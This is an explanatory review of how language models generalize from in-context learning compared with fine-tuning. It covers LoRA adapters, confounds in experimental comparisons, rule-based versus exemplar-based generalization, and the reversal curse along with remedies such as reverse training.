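# Generalization from In-Context Learning Compared with Fine-Tuning

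## Two ways to give a model new information, and what a fair comparison needs

In-context learning and fine-tuning are the two main ways to give a language model information after its original training. In-context learning places the information in the text the model reads just before it answers. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the information, which changes the model itself. Even when the information is identical word for word, the answers it supports can differ depending on the method. Researchers have disagreed about which method generalizes better, partly because the design of many of their experiments favoured one method.

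### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network's output depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Large models have billions of weights. During pretraining, developers set the weights by running the network over a very large body of text and adjusting them to raise the probability of each token that actually came next.

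A model with weights $\theta$ outputs $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, the probability of token $y_t$ given the tokens before it. To produce text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The prompt is the text that a user or program supplies at the start.

### One sentence by two routes

Take the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and the question "Who was Plato's student?", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token.

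In the prompt, the sentence $C$ stands ahead of the question $q$, and the model gives an answer $a$ the probability

$$p_{\theta_0}(a \mid C, q),$$

where $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights. The network connects question and sentence through a mechanism called attention. It turns each token into a key vector and a value vector. Each later token also has a query vector, which the network compares with the keys of the tokens before it, and it then mixes in their values in proportion to the match. So when the network reaches the end of the question, "Plato" and "Aristotle" are both still there to draw on. The weights stay at $\theta_0$ throughout. Delete the sentence from the prompt and nothing of it remains.

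Fine-tuning needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training text. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, use the standard one. For a single text $s$ of $m$ tokens it is

$$\ell_\theta(s) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}).$$

The loss on a whole training set, $L(\theta)$, is the mean of $\ell_\theta(s)$ over its texts. One term for the example sentence is $-\log p_\theta(\text{Aristotle} \mid \text{Plato taught})$. If the model gives "Aristotle" a probability of 0.02 at that point, the term is about 3.9; at 0.5 it is about 0.7. The training program works out how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

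$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It usually repeats this over several passes through the data, called epochs. Then the sentence is gone. The question arrives alone, and the model answers with $p_{\theta^*}(a \mid q)$, where $\theta^*$ are the new weights. Whatever use it can make of the sentence has to come from the difference between $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$. The loss also has no term for the probability of "Plato" after "Aristotle's teacher was", a gap that matters for the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails at questions that require "B is A".

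Ghosh and colleagues liken fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. The analogy suits facts best, but both methods can also use worked examples of a task. For instance, sixteen inputs with their correct labels can be placed in a prompt before a new input, or used as a training set. Fine-tuning on such pairs commonly computes the loss only on the label tokens, given the input.

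### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020 with 175 billion weights, each new task then needs its own copy of all 175 billion. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper form, low-rank adaptation. A network keeps its weights in matrices. LoRA holds each pretrained matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it. For an input $x$ the layer now computes

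$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

Here $W_0$ is $d \times k$, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. A $12{,}288 \times 12{,}288$ matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million weights, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. Hu and colleagues put such adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer, which cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

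Training adapters is still fine-tuning, since $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ is a changed weight matrix. It is less clear whether adapters learn the same things as full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that they did as well as full fine-tuning or better. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by the company Thinking Machines, supports this for small and medium-sized training sets when the adapters are on all the layers. It also reports that adapters fall behind when the data exceed their capacity. The gap is wider on code and mathematics, according to the literature review in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which reports that adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2.

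Adapter training and full fine-tuning also produce different weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) decomposed the changed matrices and found that their structure differed greatly between the two methods. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that models with adapters stay closer to the pretrained model's token probabilities. A failure to generalize after adapter training is therefore weak evidence about full fine-tuning, and vice versa. Ghosh and colleagues used only full fine-tuning and acknowledge that adapters might have led to different conclusions.

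### How researchers score the answers

Many experiments never let the model write anything. They take a list of candidate answers, compute the probability that the model gives to each, and count the item as correct if the right one ranks highest. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, call this rank classification. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so a long answer such as "Alexander the Great" starts at a disadvantage against "Plato". A common correction is to average over the $T$ tokens of the answer $y$ to a question $x$:

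$$\beta(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The details of this scoring matter. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compares only the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No", so a model can be marked correct on an item even if it would have written neither word. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025), the candidate answers do not appear in the prompt, so the model cannot reason by elimination.

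The alternative is to have the model write an answer, which a program compares with a reference by exact match or a measure of overlap. Lampinen and colleagues used one such measure, ROUGE-L, for a task in which the model had to transform mathematical expressions. Generation is harder than multiple choice because a random choice among four candidates is right a quarter of the time, whereas a random string of tokens is almost never correct. Partial knowledge can therefore show up in a multiple-choice score but not in a generation score.

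Ghosh and colleagues argue that comparing the two methods' raw loss on the same test text, though simpler, is misleading. Fine-tuning changes the weights and in-context learning changes the text before the test item, and either change can shift the loss for reasons unrelated to learning. Ranking right answers against wrong ones within each method avoids this problem, because both kinds of answer are scored with the same weights and prompt.

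### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

An in-distribution test uses new items of the same kind as the examples the model received, while an out-of-distribution test uses items that differ from them systematically. Mosbach and colleagues worked mainly with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They gave models examples from a standard dataset, then tested them on more items from that dataset and on HANS, a set designed to detect when models rely on shortcuts. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer", even though the two sentences contain the same words. A model that has learned to look for shared words does well on the ordinary items but badly on pairs like this one. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the correct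 rule stays the same.

For facts, researchers more often use a held-out split, where they keep one kind of item, such as reversals, out of the data and test on it afterwards. Lampinen and colleagues add questions that rephrase the training facts, to check that the model learned them. Without that check, a failure on reversals could just mean that the model hadn't learned the original facts.

A test labeled "out-of-distribution" is not necessarily harder. Ghosh and colleagues compared the two methods on MNLI, a large public dataset for natural language inference, and found nearly the same results whether the test items came from the same genre of text as the examples or from other genres.

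### What can spoil a comparison

A fair comparison should be data-matched, meaning that both methods get the same information, but the limited length of the prompt often prevents this. The OPT models that Mosbach and colleagues used can read at most 2,048 tokens, and 32 examples from one of their datasets exceeded that limit, so their main comparison used at most 16. For their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only about an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts made the models perform worse. Many of the facts recur across documents, but the prompt could still lack a fact that a question needs, which would put in-context learning at a disadvantage.

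*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a theoretical paper, separately considers the case where the examples don't all fit in the prompt, and the unseen ones limit what the prompt can contribute. When all the examples fit and the model retains them, any advantage of fine-tuning over in-context learning is, under the paper's assumptions, a lower bound on how much more the model could have gained from its prompt than it did.

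Model size has distorted results in both directions. Mosbach and colleagues note that most earlier work compared prompted models as large as GPT-3 with fine-tuned ones as small as RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million weights, 500 times fewer. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) concludes that prompting with well-chosen examples beats fine-tuning, but Ghosh and colleagues object that its prompted models were larger. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with T0, an 11-billion-weight model that scored 72.4% after fine-tuning, against 66.6% for GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. But T0 scored 66.9% with neither fine-tuning nor examples, because of earlier training on many similar tasks. Fine-tuning added 5.5 points, but T0 already matched GPT-3 beforehand, so the final gap of 5.8 points reflects the choice of models as well as method.

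Fine-tuning can also do worse than in-context learning because it was poorly tuned. Ghosh and colleagues note that Yin and colleagues (2024) trained for a single epoch and Awadalla and colleagues (2022) for two to five, and that both found in-context learning better. In their own experiments, the best result typically came after 7.5 epochs for Llama 2 models and after 37 for Llama 3, so a cap of five would have stopped the Llama 3 training far too early. The learning rate matters as much. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for adapters was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so an experimenter who uses the same rate for both will undertrain the adapter or set the rate too high for full fine-tuning.

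A fair comparison also depends on which saved version of the model, or checkpoint, is reported. When Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on ordinary items, only the largest models did well out of distribution. Smaller models also did well when checkpoints were chosen by out-of-distribution accuracy, but that method uses information from the test itself. Prompting results similarly depend on the wording and order of the examples, so they drew ten sets of examples and tried up to three wordings.

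"Plato taught Aristotle" would be a poor test sentence because the fact appears many times in the training data of any model pretrained on web text. A correct answer would show nothing about in-context learning or fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues avoid this problem by using invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", and confirm that the model scores near chance without fine-tuning or the information in context. But invented words can also lower scores. In-context performance dropped sharply when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrity names in an existing dataset with nonsense. Public benchmarks can inflate scores if the model has already been trained on them. Ghosh and colleagues suspect, without direct proof, that this is why Qwen-2.5-7B, a 2024 model, did unusually well under both methods on MNLI, which appeared in 2018.

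An experiment can also accidentally favor one method by letting only one model write out its reasoning before it answers. A model can use those intermediate steps as further context, so if only the prompted model writes them, the experiment measures the effect of the reasoning along with that of the method. Lampinen and colleagues encountered this issue in their task with mathematical expressions. Fine-tuning on eight examples worked better when each training answer began with a remark on the type of expression, but the benefit disappeared when the remark came after the answer. They take this as a sign that the remark may have helped mostly at test time, as an intermediate step toward the answer.

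Even with the same data, the two methods can require different amounts of computation, because in-context learning processes the data again for each question, while fine-tuning processes it only during training. Liu and colleagues use the standard estimate that a model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token to read text and $6N$ to train on it. Suppose a prompt holds $C$ tokens of information. Rereading it for $n$ questions takes $2NCn$ operations, and training on it for $E$ epochs takes $6NCE$, so the two are equal at $n = 3E$. With the 40 epochs that Mosbach and colleagues used, fine-tuning would require less total computation after 120 questions. A server can avoid the rereading by storing the prompt's keys and values, but Liu and colleagues calculate that this would take over 144 gigabytes of memory for GPT-3 with 32 long examples. Ghosh and colleagues match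 the data but not the computing resources.

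## Classifying an unseen combination of features

Suppose a model learns that a red triangle is a "hib", a red square is a "hib" and a blue square is a "fep". It then has to label a blue triangle, a combination it has never seen. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used such problems to compare how transformers generalize from information in the prompt and from information in their weights. Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models.

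The colours are A (red) and B (blue), and the shapes are X (triangle) and W (square). The model sees AX, AW and BW, and is then tested on BX. This design is called partial exposure because the model sees triangles in only one of the two colours.

A rule-based learner uses the fewest features that account for the labels. Colour alone accounts for all three examples, while shape can't, since one square is a hib and the other is a fep. The rule "blue things are feps" therefore makes the blue triangle a fep. An exemplar-based learner instead compares the new item with the examples on all their features:

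| Example | Label | Features shared with the blue triangle (BX) |
|---|---|---|
| AX, red triangle | hib | 1 (triangle) |
| AW, red square | hib | 0 |
| BW, blue square | fep | 1 (blue) |

The closest hib and the closest fep each share one feature with the blue triangle, so they are equally similar to it. An exemplar-based learner should therefore answer "hib" about half the time and "fep" otherwise.

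Neither answer is a mistake, because the three examples also fit the idea that only blue squares are feps. The test measures inductive bias, a learner's tendency towards one generalization when several fit the data.

### Transformers trained from scratch

Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch, so knowledge of real colours and shapes could not affect the results. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature, with some random variation around a typical value. The model read 12 labelled items followed by an unlabelled one, and the training loss depended only on its prediction for the last item.

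To test generalization from the weights, the researchers kept every item's label fixed throughout training and made the 12 labelled items useless for the prediction, so the model could succeed only by storing the labels in its weights. It trained on AX, AW and BW. When tested on BX, it followed the rule completely in all ten training runs.

To test how the model generalizes from examples in a prompt, the researchers first trained it to use such examples. Each training sequence contained four examples of each of three kinds of item, then a new item of one of those kinds. The researchers reassigned items and labels at random for every sequence, so memorizing them didn't help. The model could solve these sequences using either rules or similarity, so the training favoured neither. The researchers then put AX, AW and BW in the prompt and tested the model on BX. It chose A's label and B's label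 about equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would.

A model that was guessing could also split its answers evenly. To rule this out, the prompt included examples with a third label, which a guessing model would also have chosen. BW appeared twice as often as the other combinations so that A's and B's labels were equally common. Repeating BW could pull a similarity-based learner towards B's label, but the results had the same pattern without the repetition.

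Training could overcome the bias towards similarity. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on sequences with AX, AW and BW in the prompt and BX as the query, always with B's label as the correct answer. The model then followed the rule on new sequences. This shows that a transformer can learn to apply rules to its prompt, but because the training sequences had the same format as the test, the result gives little indication of how other training data would affect the model. Adding layers, attention heads or classes of item did not overcome the bias.

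The comparison between weights and prompt uses the same three combinations but different amounts of data. The prompt holds 12 labelled items, while training ran for 200,000 steps of 32 sequences each, or 6.4 million predictions. Chan and colleagues point out that comparing items with examples is useful when data are scarce, so the number of examples may explain part of the difference. Training from scratch also differs from fine-tuning, which starts with a model that already has biases.

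### Pretrained language models

Chan and colleagues then gave the test to language models pretrained on web text, with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. The prompt contained sentences such as "a red triangle is hib", each repeated six times in shuffled order, and the model had to complete "a blue triangle is". The researchers averaged the results over four ways of describing the objects, such as "red circle" and "a circle that is red".

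A pretrained model may already favour colour or shape, so the researchers added a control condition with only the red triangle and the blue square in the prompt. Colour and shape then predict the label equally well. The 70-billion-weight model more often answered according to colour, which means that a colour-based answer in the main test would not by itself show that the model had found a rule. The measure of rule use is therefore a difference:

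$$P(\text{answer follows the predictive feature} \mid \text{partial exposure}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{control}).$$

The main test adds the red square, which shares neither color nor shape with the blue triangle. Adding it should not affect an exemplar-based learner, whose score would be zero. It is decisive for a rule-based learner because it shows that shape does not predict the label.

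The largest model scored above zero whether colour or shape was the predictive feature. Rule use was lower in the model with 7 billion parameters and close to zero in the one with 1 billion, which behaved much like the small transformers trained from scratch. Three sizes are limited evidence of a trend, but the result shows that in-context learning does not always lead to exemplar-based generalization.

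Chan and colleagues did not test how the pretrained models generalize from their weights, which would have required control over the training data and expensive retraining. The finding that generalization from weights is rule-based therefore comes only from the small transformers. The experiments can't show whether a 70-billion-weight model would follow rules more or less after fine-tuning than it does from its prompt.

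### Weights do not always favour rules

The partial-exposure test comes from Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, who based it on psychology experiments about how people learn categories. They compared it with a "zero-shot" condition in which the learner sees only AW and BW. In the coloured-shapes example, it would see a red square and a blue square, and then have to label a blue triangle. Rules and similarity both give "fep". Adding the red triangle (AX) changes nothing for a rule-based learner but pulls an exemplar-based one towards "hib". Their measure is the resulting drop in accuracy on BX:

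$$\text{EvR} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{zero-shot}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{partial exposure}}.$$

A score of zero indicates reliance on rules, and higher scores indicate more reliance on examples. In a simple task with two numerical features, a linear classifier scored zero, and a method that predicts from nearby examples scored high. Small neural networks scored in between.

On real data, networks showed a clear bias towards examples. Dasgupta and colleagues trained one to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Accuracy on the unseen combination was 84% in the zero-shot condition and 30.1% after partial exposure. Part of this drop may be because the network learned to detect "film" more easily than sentiment. But in separate experiments on photographs of faces, the bias remained after the researchers accounted for how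 easy each feature was to learn. Removing all the blond women from one network's training data raised its accuracy at recognizing blond men as male from about 60% to 75%.

These networks learned through their weights, as did the transformers that followed the rule completely in Chan and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different types of network and different data, and neither paper isolates which difference matters. It is therefore too broad to conclude that learning through weights favours rules.

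There is also some evidence about weights in a pretrained language model. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, whose training data is public, turns invented adjectives into nouns. For "cormasive", for example, they compared the probabilities of "cormasivity" and "cormasiveness". They also fitted a rule-based model and an exemplar-based model to words from GPT-J's training data and checked which better predicted GPT-J's choices.

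For adjectives ending in "-able" or "-ish", which nearly always take the same noun ending, the exemplar-based and rule-based models matched GPT-J equally well. They differed on less regular adjectives, such as those ending in "-ous", where the best exemplar-based model matched GPT-J on 70% of words and the best rule-based model on 66%. For "-ive", the figures were 69% and 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These margins are small, but Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J's preferences depended on how often individual words appeared in its training data, even for regular endings, which would not happen if it were applying a pure rule.

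### Rankings and combinations

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, found a contrast similar to Chan and colleagues' in a ranking task. Small transformers learned which of two images ranks higher in an order of seven, from A to G. Training covered only neighbours, such as B and C, and the test used pairs further apart, such as B and E. As with the blue triangle, the training data do not determine the answer, because nothing in them shows that the relation is transitive.

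Transformers that learned a single ranking in their weights also ordered the distant pairs, and were more accurate the further apart the items were. Transformers trained to read a new ranking from each prompt did well on neighbouring pairs but failed on distant ones, except when one of the items was at the end of the ranking. An end item ranks above or below all the others, so the model can get those pairs right without any chain of inference. The researchers traced the failure to attention heads that find a matching pair in the prompt and copy its label. Copying works for B and C but not for B and E, because the prompt contains no label for that pair.

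In-context learning succeeded on distant pairs when training included them. More surprisingly, it also succeeded after pretraining on linear regression problems, which involve fitting a linear relationship to numbers in the prompt. Geerts and colleagues' explanation is that this pretraining leads the model to represent each item as a number on a scale. If A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's.

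Geerts and colleagues also tested pretrained language models, which did better when the stated order matched real-world sizes, as in whale, dolphin, goldfish. They interpret this as evidence that knowledge in the weights supports more transitive inference. However, a model may have learned from its training text that whales are larger than goldfish, so it could answer without transitive inference.

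Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, found nearly the opposite contrast, with in-context learning better at rules. In their task, each coloured animal has a place on a five-by-five grid, where the colour sets one coordinate and the animal sets the other. The learner sees nine of the 25 combinations and has to place the other 16. Transformers trained from scratch on the nine could learn them but did poorly on the rest. Transformers that had first been trained on many similar tasks, and were then given the nine examples in the prompt, placed the unseen combinations almost perfectly.

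The two results are compatible. Chan and colleagues' test requires the learner to ignore a feature, whereas Russin and colleagues' grid requires it to combine two. In a simpler category task that needed only one feature, Russin and colleagues' transformers generalized well from their weights too. In addition, the practice tasks all followed simple rules, much like the training that made Chan and colleagues' transformers apply rules to their prompts. When Russin and colleagues rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates, in-context learning failed.

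Their main interest was the order of the examples. People learn rule-governed tasks better when related examples are grouped together, or "blocked". In an earlier human study of the grid task, 47 of 58 participants generalized after blocked examples, compared with 36 of 60 after shuffled ones. In-context learning also worked better with blocked examples, because the practice tasks were blocked. Learning in the weights worked better with shuffled examples, because training on one block tended to overwrite what the model had learned from the previous one.

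The two kinds of learning also interact. If a model can already answer correctly from the examples in its prompt, it makes few errors during training, so its weights change little. When Russin and colleagues blocked some of the model's attention to the examples, it learned more slowly but retained more once the examples were removed.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also placed unseen coloured animals well from nine examples in the prompt. They did better when the examples were blocked, and did poorly on the rotated grid. Russin and colleagues did not fine-tune either model because of the cost, so their work, like that of Chan and colleagues, leaves the same question about pretrained models open.

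### Which data favour which bias

The training data affect both whether a model uses its prompt and how it generalizes from it. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) showed people and small transformers a ring of images and labels. The correct label was always three steps clockwise from the queried image. Learners could work out this rule or memorize the label for each image.

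When all images were equally common in training, both people and transformers learned the rule and applied it to new images. When a few images dominated, both memorized the labels instead. People's accuracy on new images fell from 85.7% after the most varied training to 17.0% after the most repetitive, while their accuracy on familiar images without a useful context rose from 7.3% to 97.4%. Because the familiar images came from training, that second test measured recall rather than generalization from the weights.

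Repetition can also make knowledge in the weights less flexible. Mun, Sap and Elazar (*LECAT*, 2026) trained a model with 68 million weights on simple stories with added facts about invented categories. Repeating a fact in the same plain form made the model worse at adjusting its answer when circumstances should change it, such as when an airplane has a broken engine and the fact is "airplanes are fast". The model did better when plain statements were mixed with examples, exceptions and explanations of when the fact holds.

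The experiments show fairly consistently that, when generalizing from a prompt, transformers compare and copy examples if that is enough to solve their training tasks, and apply rules if the tasks require them. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language has enough rule-like structure to teach large models to apply rules. Their experiments on artificial data make this explanation plausible, but they did not vary the text used to train the language models. The results on categories also may not carry over to facts. Lampinen and colleagues later found that, for facts, pretrained models usually generalize more flexibly from context than from fine-tuning.

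## Facts stated in one direction and asked in the other

For facts, the best-known difference between the two methods is in how well models can reverse a statement. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", then asked who directed it. The models could often describe Barrington when given her name, but almost never produced her name when given the description. When the statement was in the prompt instead, models from the same family reversed it almost perfectly.

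### Fictional celebrities

The researchers had GPT-4 invent the names and descriptions, and divided the facts into three sets of 30. One set always put the name before the description, and another always put the description first. The third set stated each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models had a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, which made 3,600 short documents. The test questions used wordings that did not appear in training.

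These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because descriptions are harder to match exactly than names. The reverse scores are below the 3.3% a model would get by randomly naming one of the 30 people in the description-first set.

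To detect partial knowledge, Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability the models assigned to the correct name with the probability they assigned to a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference, so there was no measurable sign that training had taught the models which name went with a description.

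Changing the batch size and learning rate did not help, and full fine-tuning of Llama 7B failed in the same way. Trained on a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. The researchers also trained Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the models answered over 80% of held-out questions correctly, but with the equivalent instruction "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", they answered under 7% correctly.

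The failure is not limited to fine-tuning. According to Berglund and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li found it at about the same time in models they trained from scratch on synthetic data (*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2, Knowledge Manipulation*, 2023). In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) repeated one of Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, using biographies of 10,000 invented people. Their model gave the correct birth date for every name but never gave the correct name for a birth date.

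In a brief in-context check, Berglund and colleagues put one statement in the prompt, along with three worked examples of reversal, and asked for the fact in the other order. Accuracy was 96.67% in one case and 100% in the other seven, even for the model with 350 million weights. The models can therefore reverse a statement, but the comparison is not data-matched, because the fine-tuned models had to find one fact among 90, while the prompted models had the relevant statement directly before the question. Lampinen and colleagues later ran a stricter test by placing a whole reversal dataset in context.

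### Real parents and children

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that models had already learned. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it ten times for a child of each parent and counted a success if any answer was right, but it named the celebrity in only 33% of cases. For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Cruise when asked for Pfeiffer's son.

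The likely explanation is that web text about celebrities usually mentions the celebrity first. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative. The 1,573 pairs also include only those for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, which widens the gap. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, but the Llama 1 base models had no such training and were still much better at naming the parent than the child.

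### What one training step changes

A very small model is enough to show why training in one direction can leave the other untouched. Suppose that every name or description is a single token. Token $a$ has an input vector $e_a$, which the model uses when it reads the token, and an output vector $u_a$, which it uses to score the token as a continuation. One weight matrix $W$ connects the two. The score of $b$ after $a$ is

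$$s(b \mid a) = u_b \cdot W e_a,$$

and the model turns the scores of all tokens into probabilities $p(v \mid a)$ in the usual way, by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum.

Now train on "$a$ then $b$". The loss is $-\log p(b \mid a)$, and one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_b - \bar u)\,e_a^{\top}, \qquad \bar u = \sum_v p(v \mid a)\,u_v.$$

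Here $\bar u$ is the expected output vector, the average of all output vectors weighted by how likely the model thought each token was. The step changes the trained score by

$$\Delta s(b \mid a) = \eta\,\lVert e_a\rVert^2\; u_b\cdot(u_b - \bar u),$$

which is large as long as the model does not yet expect $b$. The reversed score changes by

$$\Delta s(a \mid b) = \eta\,(e_a \cdot e_b)\; u_a\cdot(u_b - \bar u).$$

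The factor $e_a \cdot e_b$ measures how similar the two input vectors are, and is close to zero for unrelated names. If all the vectors are random unit vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of any two typically has a magnitude of about 1/64. The other factor is about as small, so the reversed score changes by only roughly $\eta/4096$ and is as likely to fall as to rise, while the forward score rises by nearly $\eta$.

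Greater similarity between $a$ and $b$ would not solve the problem. When the model reads $b$, the step adds $\eta\,(e_a\cdot e_b)(u_b - \bar u)$ to its output. This term points towards $b$ and does not favour $a$ over any other name, which matches the finding that the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

Order matters much less in a prompt. For example, a prompt might contain the statement about Barrington followed by "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?". The title in the question can produce a query vector that matches the keys of the same title in the statement. The title in the statement comes after "Daphne Barrington", so the value vectors of its tokens can already carry her name, and attention passes it on to the answer. If the question is about Barrington instead, her name can match the same name in the statement, and the model can continue from there to the title.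 Matching works in either direction because attention compares the question with the statement itself, whereas the training step taught the model only to get from $a$ to $b$.

### How the published theories differ

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses nearly the same model, but with one vector per token for both roles. In the simplest case, each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Training on token $i$ followed by token $j$ then raises the matrix entry $W_{ji}$ (in the notation used here), but the reverse question depends on a different entry, $W_{ij}$.

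Their main theorem covers random, nearly perpendicular vectors. The training data contain many pairs in both orders and one pair in the forward order only. If $L$ is the training loss and $L^{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the missing reversal, then with high probability

$$\frac{L^{\text{rev}}(t)}{L^{\text{rev}}(0)} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

at every time $t$ in training, where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, training could cut its own loss to a thousandth and the reversal loss would still keep at least 93% of its starting value. The pairs seen in both orders don't help, just as the both-orders set did not help GPT-3. Zhu and colleagues extend the argument to one-layer transformers under further assumptions.

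Kitouni and colleagues describe the problem in terms of probability. The chain rule allows two ways to write the probability of a pair:

$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b \mid a) = p(b)\,p(a \mid b).$$

For a true probability distribution, the two sides are equal. A network trained from left to right learns $p(a)$ and $p(b \mid a)$, but nothing forces the value it computes for $p(a \mid b)$ to agree with them. A text of $D$ tokens has $D!$ such orderings, and standard training uses one. This account is more general than the derivation because it applies to any information that comes late in a text and is needed to predict something earlier. It describes which predictions go untrained but does not explain why a network fails to work them out from the ones it has learned.

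Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, give evidence that the failure is not inevitable in transformers. They trained standard transformers on facts in which each person and relation was a single token with its own vector. Most of the facts appeared in both directions, and for the rest the model saw one direction and had to supply the other. The correct answer usually ranked at or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (a score of 1 means the right answer always comes first). These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best on the test items over 3 million training steps, but they still contradict the idea that left-to-right training can never produce reversal. The derivation assumes fixed token vectors and a single matrix, whereas these networks could also learn the vectors and combine several layers.

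When Wang and Sun gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0%. They propose two causes. First, the network forms one representation of a person in its lower layers when the name is in the input and another in its upper layers when it is about to output the name, and it may never connect the two. Second, names share tokens, so a training step on one person also changes the representations of others. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the activations from which a layer builds the representations of two people, a step on one person changes the other's representation in proportion to $\alpha \cdot \beta$.

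To test this, they built a network that predicts a representation of the next person instead of the tokens of the name. It learned reversals, but did worse when it had more layers or when more people shared a name. Adding a memory layer that keeps the representations of different people separate raised its accuracy considerably. These results support both proposed causes, but the researchers had to specify where the representations of people would be, and nobody knows this in advance for ordinary text.

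### Changing the training

The most direct remedy is to train on both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on every text twice, once as written and once backwards, while keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. The example sentence would become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". They argue that collecting more ordinary text is not enough, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

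Reversed training text must keep names intact. When Kitouni and colleagues tested a model on recalling keys from values, reversing every token left backward accuracy at 0%, while reversing whole entities solved the task. Token-by-token reversal turns a name into "Barrington Daphne", so the model isn't trained to produce "Daphne Barrington" after the title. Someone therefore has to find the names in the training text before reversing it.

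Reversal can also teach false inferences, because "Alice likes Bob" does not imply "Bob likes Alice". When Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on reversed entities without marking them as reversed, it made this mistake in 44% of cases. Adding markers around the reversed text eliminated the mistakes.

Reverse training also doubles the number of tokens, so it either takes about twice the computation or covers only half as much distinct text. Golovneva and colleagues report that it gives better results than ordinary training on standard tasks when both use the same data, and far better results on reversals when both use the same amount of computation.

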